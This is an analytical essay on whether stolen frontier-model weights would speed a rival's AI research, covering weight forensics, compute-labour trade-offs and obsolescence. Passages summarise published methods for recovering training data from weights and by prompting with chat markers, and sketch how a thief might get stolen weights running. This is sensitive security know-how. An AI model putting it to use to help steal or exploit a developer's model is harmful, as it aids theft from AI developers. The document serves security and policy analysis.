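In autumn 2026, models do much of the labour that leads to new insights at Anthropic and OpenAI. They can also find insights themselves when people give them a clear target and an automatic way to score the results. The evidence that they can decide what to look for is much weaker.

This judgement relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Benchmarks do not fill the gap because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues, they may not reflect how much laboratories have actually automated. The most direct test of the premise would be to measure the share of a developer's technical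 advances that AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues count that share among the biggest unknowns and ask companies to publish it.

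## What the weights of a research model contain

The second premise is that whoever steals a model's weights also gets its ability to find new algorithmic insights. The thief does get most of that ability, but not most of the developer's own research knowledge. A thief can work out the architecture from the file and recover some of the training data, but will learn little about how the developer arrived at the model. The thief also has to replace the software and records that the developer's researchers use with the model.

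### What a thief can read from the file

A weights file consists of tensors, which are grids of numbers. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant pointed out that a thief would at least get a list of the tensors and their sizes, and probably a descriptive name for each. From these the thief can usually tell how many layers the network has, along with their widths and types. This is what Banerjee means by saying that weights reveal the architecture.

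The values of the weights also give clues about how a model was trained. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Finke found that about 936 tokens had unusually small embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent each token inside the model. These tokens had probably never appeared in training, so their embeddings had been shrunk by weight decay, a common technique that gradually reduces the size of weights. Anyone who knew the learning rate (the size of each training step) could use these embeddings to estimate how many steps the training took.

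The largest English embeddings belonged to very common tokens and to tokens typical of reasoning about code. Finke suggested that OpenAI might have ended training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One reader objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, and that the argument about weight decay relied on details OpenAI might not have disclosed. Even if Finke is right, a thief would learn only that coding came last, and would still have to find out which coding tasks OpenAI used and how it scored the answers.

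### Recovering training data

Researchers have had more success in recovering data. When a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, each example pushes the weights slightly in some direction. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public text that would push the weights the same way as the developer's private data. Their method, SELECT, compares the weights before and after fine-tuning. It then searches a large collection of text for a set of documents $B$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

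$$\sum_{x \in B} g(x) \cdot (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here $g(x)$ is the change that training on document $x$ would make to the original weights, and the bracketed term is the change that actually happened. The product is large when the two changes point the same way.

Morris and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium, a small, older model, which they had fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80 per cent of news stories correctly, compared with 66 per cent after training on random passages and 88 per cent after training on the real data. SELECT therefore recovered nearly two-thirds of the difference between random and real data. On film reviews, it recovered only a third.

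SELECT finds substitutes for the private data, and those substitutes may be all a thief needs. But it requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and some training details, such as the number of steps, and a thief who took only the finished weights might have neither.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, but to estimate the proportions in which a developer mixed different kinds of data. Recovering these proportions is closer to stealing a method, because a good mixture can produce a better model with less training. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets and tried to recover the proportions. Their best estimates were wrong by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.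 A thief would already have to know a lot about the secret dataset to use the method, because it requires samples from the same sources, sorted into categories.

A simpler approach is to run the model and let it reproduce its training examples. In post-training, developers put special markers around each part of a conversation to show who is speaking. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They gave it only the markers that open a user's turn, and it generated questions and answers, many of which closely matched real post-training examples. Ordinary text matching missed most of these matches because small details differed, such as the incorrect answer choices in a multiple-choice question. Comparing the texts by meaning found ten times as many matches as text matching did, by a conservative estimate.

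Barbero and colleagues then filtered about 930,000 generated examples and used them to post-train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. It did about as well as a model trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks. It scored 78 per cent on a test of school mathematics, against 74 per cent for the other model, but only 50 per cent on a test of following instructions, against 66 per cent. The researchers also recovered most of the benefit of a dataset for reinforcement learning. A thief could use this technique more easily than a customer, because providers of closed models normally control the markers.

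These experiments used small models, and a frontier model might give up more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), larger models were generally more likely to reproduce training text. Recovery is also very uneven. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book when given the book's first few words. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. An internal research memo would be more like an obscure book if it appeared only once in the training data, though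 a developer might repeat it on purpose.

### What the file leaves out

None of these techniques recovers the research that led to the model. Suppose a developer tries fifty ways of scheduling a training run and uses the best one. The other forty-nine experiments produced other sets of weights, and the stolen file contains nothing about them. The thief also doesn't get the exact training procedure or the developer's reasons for choosing it.

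The Chinchilla finding was about how a model's size should relate to the amount of text it is trained on. The developer learned this by training many models of different sizes. A thief with the weights of one model could have read its size from them, but to learn the finding, the thief would also have had to know how much text the developer used and guess that the ratio was deliberate.

Open-weight models provide a practical test of what can be learned from weights, because anyone can study them for as long as they like. DeepSeek published the weights of both its R1 reasoning model and the base model it started from. Morris and colleagues note that people have still speculated a good deal about what data DeepSeek used to turn the base model into R1.

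Better tools may recover more. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), a review of research that treats weights as a kind of data, weights reflect the dynamics of training as well as the architecture. A thief could also ask another language model to interpret the file. However, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model that correctly names the dataset behind some weights may be drawing on prior knowledge of public datasets. That knowledge would not help with a developer's secret methods.

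### Research skill and the software around it

The weights are much more useful for doing new research. They contain the model's knowledge of the published literature and its ability to write code, design comparisons and interpret results. If training has given the model good judgement about which experiments to run, the weights contain that too. A thief who runs the model gets all of these skills, even without understanding how the developer trained them.

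But a model can't do research by itself. It produces text, and other software has to turn that text into experiments. The table lists the main things a developer's research model relies on outside its weights.

| Outside the weights | What it is for | What a thief without it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Carrying out the model's commands, returning the results and managing long tasks | Use public agent software or have the model write some |
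| Training code | Training new models across many chips | Use its own or public code, which may be less efficient |
| Evaluation suites | Finding out whether a change made a model better | Use public benchmarks and build private tests |
| Datasets | Training new models and testing ideas | Use its own data and generate more with the stolen model |
| Experiment records | Knowing what the developer has tried, including failures | Run the experiments again |
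| Serving systems | Running many copies of the model cheaply | Adapt public software and pay more per answer at first |

Experiment records are probably the hardest to replace, because the thief has to use compute on experiments to rediscover what didn't work. Agent software is probably the easiest, although it can make a large difference. If a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, the model succeeds $0.95^{20} \approx 36$ per cent of the time. If the agent software tests each step and lets the model try again once after a failed test, the chance of failing a step falls to $0.05^2 = 0.25$ per cent, assuming the tests catch every mistake and the second attempt is as reliable as the first. The model then succeeds $0.9975^{20} \approx 95$ per cent of the time with the same weights. Real tests miss mistakes, and a model that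 failed once is more likely to fail again, so the real gain would be smaller.

Little public evidence shows how much a developer's private software adds to research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated only one experiment with OpenAI's model and agent software. The result suggests that the first agent software was not the only cause of the agents' poor research decisions. But because the model and the software changed together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

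Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve depends more obviously on software outside the weights, because it can't improve a program without an automatic test. A thief with the weights could easily write a test for whether a matrix multiplication is faster. Testing whether a new training method improves a frontier model is much harder, and takes training code, good evaluations and a lot of chips.

The premise therefore holds best for a rival laboratory that already trains its own large models. Such a laboratory has its own version of nearly everything in the table, so it would lose relatively little by taking only the weights. A thief with no AI laboratory would have to build the rest first.

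### A model that never saw internal documents

Suppose first that the developer trained its research model on public text and on coding and research exercises, but not on any of its internal documents. A thief could read the architecture and perhaps extract some of the exercises, as Barbero and colleagues did. But if the developer had a secret training method that halved its costs, the model would contain no description of it. If the thief asked the model how the developer made it, the model would guess from public knowledge, and the guess might sound convincing.

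The thief could still use the model for research. It would start from the published literature and whatever the thief already knew, and it might rediscover the secret method after enough experiments. It would also repeat some of the developer's failures, because the weights would contain no record of them.

### A model that learns from its developer's research

At least one developer has reportedly trained a model on internal material. In 2024, Benzinga's *Google quietly integrates AI model Goose to enhance code writing efficiency* relayed a Business Insider report about Goose, a descendant of the Gemini models. According to internal documents, Goose was trained on 25 years of Google's engineering expertise and could answer questions about the company's technologies and write code with its internal tools.

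Google now seems to be doing more of this. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* and Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) both relay a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the company is training coding models on its internal code and can't release them publicly. Neither article mentions training on research notes or the code that trains Gemini, so their weights may contain a lot about Google's software and very little about its AI methods. Google's internal code also looks very different from public code, according to The Decoder. Some of what the models learned from it would be useless to a thief, because skill with Google's private tools doesn't help someone who lacks them.

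Agent-2, the model that China steals in *AI 2027*, is a more extreme case. Its training never really finishes. OpenBrain updates the weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated, and the training includes many research tasks. The scenario does not specify whether OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 on records of its real experiments. If it did, the weights could hold much of what an ordinary model lacks, such as which methods failed last month and what the researchers concluded.

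The thief would still have to extract this information from the weights. Barbero and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model a million times more likely to generate some training questions, but this raised their probability only from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If the thief let the model generate text without guidance, one of these questions would appear about once in 100,000 attempts. Asking about a particular topic might work better, although the thief would have to separate real memories from plausible inventions, which could be done by experiment. Even if only one in ten of the methods the model described was real, testing ten would usually take much less work than discovering one from scratch.

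Continual training could also improve the model's research skill. In *AI 2027*, research taste is hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. OpenBrain later builds training environments that give many copies of a model chips and research challenges and score their progress. A thief would get whatever taste the model had acquired this way, but not the environments. The stolen copy would stop learning after the theft unless the thief built a similar training process or passed its skills to a new model by training that model on the copy's answers.

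Daily updates might also let a thief who took the weights on two consecutive days learn something about what the developer taught the model in between. SELECT and WARP both need weights from before and after a period of training, and the thief could in principle compare the two copies in the same way. Nobody seems to have tried this on a frontier model, and a thief might not be able to steal the weights twice.

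### A bare file of numbers

The least favourable case for the thief is a file with no code to run it. The forum discussion began with this case, for an unreleased model with no public documentation. The thief could work out much of the architecture from the sizes of the tensors, but some parts of a network have no weights. One is the activation function, a simple mathematical operation that the network applies to the output of each unit. If every layer used the same standard function, the thief could try each candidate and see which gave sensible text. If each of 100 layers could use any of five functions, there would be $5^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{70}$. That is too many to try, so the thief would need to find clues in the weights.

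The thief would also need the tokenizer, the program that converts text into numbered tokens and back. If the tokenizer is public, the thief might identify it from the size of the model's embedding table, which usually has about one row per token. OpenAI's public tokenizer for gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, so a table with about that many rows would strongly suggest that tokenizer. A new private tokenizer would be harder to reconstruct.

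One participant guessed that getting a model to run from a list of named tensors could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas were in the architecture. The upper figure is hard to take literally, but the lower one seems reasonable. The participant pointed out that getting Google's open-weight Gemma model to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. Until the thief got the stolen model running, the file would be no use for research.

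Several participants thought the case unrealistic because anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code too. A server that runs a model must hold the software for running it, which is tiny compared with the weights. The training code and experiment records may be on other machines, so a thief might get a working model without them. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have probably taken some of OpenBrain's code before they steal Agent-2, but China's leading company still has to scramble to get the model running efficiently.

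## How much faster a thief's research would go

The third premise is that the thief has enough chips. A rival laboratory with a stolen research model needs chips to run copies of it and more chips to test the ideas those copies produce. A model that triples the pace of research at a company with millions of chips might speed up research far less for a thief with a few thousand.

### A better model and faster research

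The progress multiplier is a developer's pace of algorithmic research with AI divided by its pace without AI. Because the baseline is the developer's own pace, a slow laboratory can have a large multiplier. The multiplier also doesn't show how long the faster pace can last. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year and the multiplier suddenly rises to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks. If people would have run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, AI will run out after the same number.

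A thief can benefit from a stolen research model in two ways. The one-off gain is the jump in capability from having the model, which the thief gets even without doing any research. The speed gain is the lasting increase in the thief's rate of research from using the model.

Suppose a leading developer improves its best model by 3 units a month, a follower improves its own by 1.2, and the leader starts 6 units ahead. The gap grows by 1.8 units a month. Then suppose the follower steals a model that is only 1 unit behind the leader's best. If the theft doesn't speed up the follower's research, the gap falls to 1 unit but still grows by 1.8 units a month. If the stolen model raises the follower's pace to 2 units a month, the gap grows by only 1 unit a month.

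| | Gap at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 | 16.8 | 27.6 |
| One-off gain only | 1 | 11.8 | 22.6 |
| One-off gain and speed gain | 1 | 7 | 13 |

The one-off gain narrows the gap by 5 units at every date. The speed gain narrows it by another 0.8 units for each month that passes, which adds up to 4.8 units after six months and 9.6 after a year.

This example overstates the thief's gain, because it assumes that stealing the model closes the gap in methods as well as in models. The follower would have a better model but would still have to train its next one with its old methods. Without a speed gain, the follower's own models would overtake the stolen one after about four months, and the gap after six months would be 16.8, the same as without the theft. With the speed gain, the gap would be 12. The real figure is probably between 7 and 12, since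 the follower could also train the stolen model further or use its answers to train a new one.

### Why the multiplier does not transfer whole

A developer's multiplier depends on how many copies of the model it can run and how many of their ideas it can test. In *AI 2027*, running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 takes 6 per cent of OpenBrain's compute, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Testing ideas can take much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments (training that did not directly affect a public model's weights) and the other 10 per cent for final training runs.

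Economists use a production function to describe how much output a mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research:

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$R$ is research effort, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is cognitive labour, which can come from people or from copies of a model. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The most important term is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a laboratory that is short of chips can make up for much of the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research, however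 much the laboratory has of the other.

When $\sigma$ is 1 and compute and labour matter equally, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{K \times L}$. Suppose the leader has 100 units of each, so its research effort is 100. A thief has 20 units of compute and 2 of labour, so its research effort is $\sqrt{20 \times 2} \approx 6.3$. Copies of the stolen model then raise its labour to 20 and its research effort to $\sqrt{20 \times 20} = 20$. The thief now has ten times as much labour as before, but its research effort is only about three times as high and still a fifth of the leader's.

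As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $R = \min(K, L)$, so research effort equals the smaller input. The same thief's research effort now rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, because it had chips sitting idle for lack of researchers. But a thief that already had 20 units of labour and 20 of compute would gain nothing. Its staff could already think of enough experiments to fill its chips, so it would have no compute to run the extra ones the stolen model proposed.

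Both cases assume that running the copies takes no chips away from the thief's experiments. If it takes away a quarter of the chips, the thief's effort in the square-root case rises to $\sqrt{15 \times 20} \approx 17.3$ instead of 20.

More research effort may also speed up progress less than proportionally, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. If that power were one half, the thief's 3.2-fold rise in effort would make its algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast.

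### How easily labour replaces chips

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how laboratories had responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more laboratories should have increased their compute per employee in response. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

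Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted the raw operations a laboratory could perform, $\sigma$ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. But a laboratory may need to test ideas on models close in size to its best ones, and those models have grown enormously. When they counted how many of these near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

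The data cannot settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect $\sigma$, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate of $\sigma$ could be badly distorted, especially in the near-frontier version, where the assumption determines how many experiments each laboratory could run.

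The raw-compute estimate also varies with the data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between difficult and easy substitution. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to or below zero in every check.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

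*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. That elasticity describes how easily one research task can replace another, and the paper leaves experiment compute out of its calculations. It is still a useful middle value for seeing how much the elasticity affects the result. The table shows what a thief with 20 units of compute would gain from ten times the labour if labour and compute had equal weight.

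| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Few researchers (labour rises from 2 to 20) | Many researchers (labour rises from 20 to 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 times the research effort | No gain |
| 0.61 | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |

A thief with plenty of chips but few good researchers gains most when labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, while a thief with excellent researchers but few chips gains most when substitution is easy. China's leading laboratories seem closer to the second case, so their research would speed up less if the near-frontier estimate is right.

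The gain also depends on the weight given to each input. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, labour's share of spending shows how much it contributes at the margin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a share of 0.7, based on research and development in general. With $\sigma$ at 1, ten times the labour would then produce $10^{0.7} \approx 5$ times the research effort. But AI research uses far more computing power than most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, ten times the labour would produce about 2.2 times the research effort.

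All these calculations count a copy of the model as if it were a researcher. Tadepalli objects to this way of counting. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI can do only a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited copies, a laboratory with $L$ human researchers can produce at most

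$$L \times (1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.61 and half of all tasks automated, the limit on the thief's research is about six times what the staff could do alone. With 90 per cent automated, it is more than 350 times. The limit is proportional to the thief's own staff, so a thief who steals an AI that can do half the tasks still needs good people. As automation nears completion, chips limit the thief much more than staff do.

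### Insights that need large models

A thief with fewer chips may also gain less from each new insight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much training compute various innovations had saved. Most saved a similar proportion at every scale, and together those saved less than a factor of ten. The main exception was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An older kind of network called an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

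Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute used to train a typical notable model of 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. They estimated that, at that scale, all the innovations they considered had made training about 3,360 times as efficient. For small models, the gain was less than a hundredfold. They concluded that developers with large computing budgets have benefited more from new algorithms than developers with small ones.

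Smaller training runs gain less from better algorithms, which would be a moderate handicap for a well-equipped thief and a severe one for a poorly equipped thief. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent each time the size of a training run grows 4.1-fold. At that rate, a thief whose training runs were a fifth the size of the leader's would get about 57 per cent of the leader's efficiency gain, and one limited to a thousandth of the size would get about 9 per cent. But they extrapolated a very long way, from models with no more than 29 million weights, and did not test recent methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

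Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models and had little reason to look for others. If so, a thief could use its stolen model to look for methods that work well on a small budget.

Finding an insight can take much less compute than benefiting from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half required no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter required almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight older chips.

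Barnett infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. That would help a thief, but Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each innovation. He left out failed attempts and most of the later work that showed a method still helped at larger scales, and he could not include unpublished innovations from closed laboratories. The hardware used to develop the innovations he did count roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which is still far fewer than a leading developer owns.

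A thief with a few thousand chips could probably find useful methods, especially ones that make existing calculations faster. It would have more trouble finding out which of its ideas work on frontier models, and it would need a much larger cluster to get the full benefit.

### How many copies the thief could run

The most detailed figures for a thief's chips are the April 2025 forecasts in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected China to have the equivalent of 3 million H100s by mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added that year, 450,000 would come from smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 from Huawei's domestic production and 250,000 from legal imports. In their scenario, China's main research site has the equivalent of 2 million H100s by early 2027, when China steals Agent-2.

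An individual company could face a much tighter limit on chips. If Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks are accurate, Huawei could supply DeepSeek with only 16,000 chips. DeepSeek has others, so this is a low estimate of its total. Any estimate will also go out of date quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that added no chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share in a year.

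The number of copies a thief can run, $n$, is roughly

$$n = \frac{C \times s \times F \times u}{2 \times N \times v}$$

The top line is the computing power available for running the model, and the bottom line is what one copy uses. These are the assumptions for the low case:

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Chips, each as good as an H100 (generous for Huawei's) | 16,000 |
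| $s$ | Share of chips that run the model | 20 per cent |
| $F$ | Operations per second per chip at full speed | $10^{15}$ |
| $u$ | Fraction of full speed achieved while generating text | 10 per cent |
| $N$ | Weights the model uses for each token, at about two operations each | 1 trillion |
| $v$ | Tokens per second per copy | 50 |

The thief could run 3,200 copies, one for each chip that runs the model. Each would write nearly 40 words a second, far faster than anyone can read. With 2 million chips and the same assumptions, the thief could run 400,000 copies. Developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A model that used 200 billion weights per token, for instance, would allow five times as many copies. The calculation also leaves out the time copies spend reading and assumes the thief can group its chips into servers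 with enough memory to hold the model.

Even the low figure is about the size of OpenBrain's whole staff in *AI 2027*, so a thief short of inference compute could still have a large workforce. Running experiments would be harder. In the low case, 12,800 chips remain for experiments, or four for each copy. If training runs achieve 40 per cent of the chips' full speed, a copy with four chips would need about six years to train one model with as much compute as GPT-3, a leading model from 2020. If all the copies pooled their chips, a single training run on the scale of GPT-4 would take 45 days, and no other experiments could run during that time.

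With 2 million chips, the same pooled run would take less than nine hours. A national project on that scale could test many ideas on large models, while a company limited to the low case would have to rely on experiments on small models and hope the results carried over to larger ones.

### Better algorithms for scarce chips

A stolen research model might relieve the shortage by finding ways to do more with the same chips, as Agent-2 does for China in *AI 2027*. If a laboratory's chips ran at 20 per cent of their full speed and the model raised this to 40 per cent, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of chips. Chips cannot exceed their full speed, which limits this kind of gain, but better algorithms could keep reducing the compute each task takes.

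Tadepalli compares this to population growth. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can support twice as many, and the larger population can look for the next method. The process keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort to date at least doubles efficiency. He estimates that each doubling has raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.1, barely above the threshold, and his range of plausible values extends well below it. When he varied all his inputs at random, progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of cases, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of cases, so how much research a limited supply of chips can support is a central question even for a developer that faces no threat of theft.

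Tadepalli's argument works best for inference compute, which is the only kind in his model. The compute needed for experiments may not fall in the same way. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets a thief run twice as many experiments of the old size, but laboratories usually use the freed compute to train a better model, and then want to test ideas at close to its scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the compute for experiments and the compute for the final model go further in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

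The thief could escape this limit if its stolen model were unusually good at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Good research taste would therefore make up for a great many missing chips, but research models of 2026 have shown it less convincingly than any other skill. Such predictions may also be difficult because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the most valuable methods look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large model.

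Matching today's frontier is easier for a thief than catching up with a leader that is still improving. Today's frontier is a fixed target, so every efficiency gain reduces the compute the thief needs to reach it. A leader that is still improving can run the same model on more chips, and any method that lets the thief do more with its compute will also help the leader once the leader finds it.

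## How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it, while the developer goes on training better ones. The thief therefore has to get enough research out of the copy before a better model becomes available.

Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection with Nevo in Rodriguez and Harris's interview. He said its strength depended on what the attacker wanted. Someone who wants to do something terrible with a dangerous model wouldn't care that a better one comes out a few months later. He thought the objection was stronger for competition between countries, but that a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

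A stolen model now looks unlikely to stay useful for years to a country with a serious AI industry. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. A Chinese laboratory that stole the leading model would advance by about the length of that gap.

### How quickly a copy falls behind

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles every $d$ months, then $t$ months after the theft the copy's horizon is $2^{-t/d}$ of the frontier's. With a doubling time of four months, the copy's horizon is a quarter of the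 frontier's after eight months.

Estimates of $d$ vary. In January METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165 days on the old set. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, gives METR's older estimate as seven months and estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The post also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

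The table applies each estimate to a thief whose own models are seven months behind.

| Doubling time | Copy's horizon after 8 months, compared with the frontier's | Copy's horizon on the day of the theft, compared with the thief's own best model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45 per cent | 2.0 times as long |
| 165 days | 36 per cent | 2.4 times |
| 131 days | 28 per cent | 3.1 times |
| 110 days | 22 per cent | 3.8 times |

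When progress is faster, the copy therefore falls behind the frontier sooner, but it is further ahead of anything the thief already had, because each month of lead represents a larger gap in capability. The doubling time does not change how long the copy stays ahead of the thief's own models. If those models stay seven months behind the frontier, they take seven months to reach the copy's level. Faster progress does mean that a delay leaves the copy further behind the frontier. If the thief needs two months to get the model running, the frontier's horizon grows by 22 per cent in that time with a seven-month doubling time and by 41 per cent with a four-month one.

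It is hard to tell whether the pace has held. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

A stolen model's usefulness doesn't fall in proportion to its time horizon, because the horizon isn't a sharp cut-off. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An old copy with a quarter of the frontier's horizon would still complete some long tasks, and a thief with good engineers could break a project into shorter ones. Some projects can't easily be broken up, though, and METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. METR's tasks are also well specified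 and easy to score, so the horizon is weak evidence of research taste.

The leading model changes much more often than every eight months. Although GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023, Epoch AI counted 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Releases were still frequent in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of developers' announcements.

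But a model that loses first place can keep most of its value. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, scored 150.5 to its 150.0, a difference well inside the margin of error. A thief who stole GPT-5 in August 2025 would no longer have had the top-scoring model by October, but would hardly have noticed the difference.

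### Building a successor

The copy's rank also matters less if it can do research, because it can help the thief build a better model that then takes over the work. The thief can therefore still benefit from the copy after replacing it. But this requires the chips, data and working training code to train the better model. The copy must also speed up research more than the models the thief already had, since those presumably help too.

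The better a stolen model is at AI research, the sooner the thief can replace it with a model of its own. Suppose the thief's own models are seven months behind the stolen one, which makes the thief's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast as before. If algorithms account for half of the thief's progress, as in *AI 2027*, overall progress speeds up by only a quarter, and the thief's own models reach the stolen model's level in 5.6 months instead of seven. If the stolen model triples the speed of algorithmic research, overall progress doubles in speed and the thief catches up in 3.5 months.

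Whether the thief's progress speeds up or slows down depends on diminishing returns. In an invented case, the thief's first improved model takes six months, and each later improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each new model also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the thief gets a better model every six months. If each makes it only 1.2 times as fast, the wait grows from 6 months to 7.5 and then to 9.4. If each makes it twice as fast, the wait shrinks to 4.5 months and then to 3.4.

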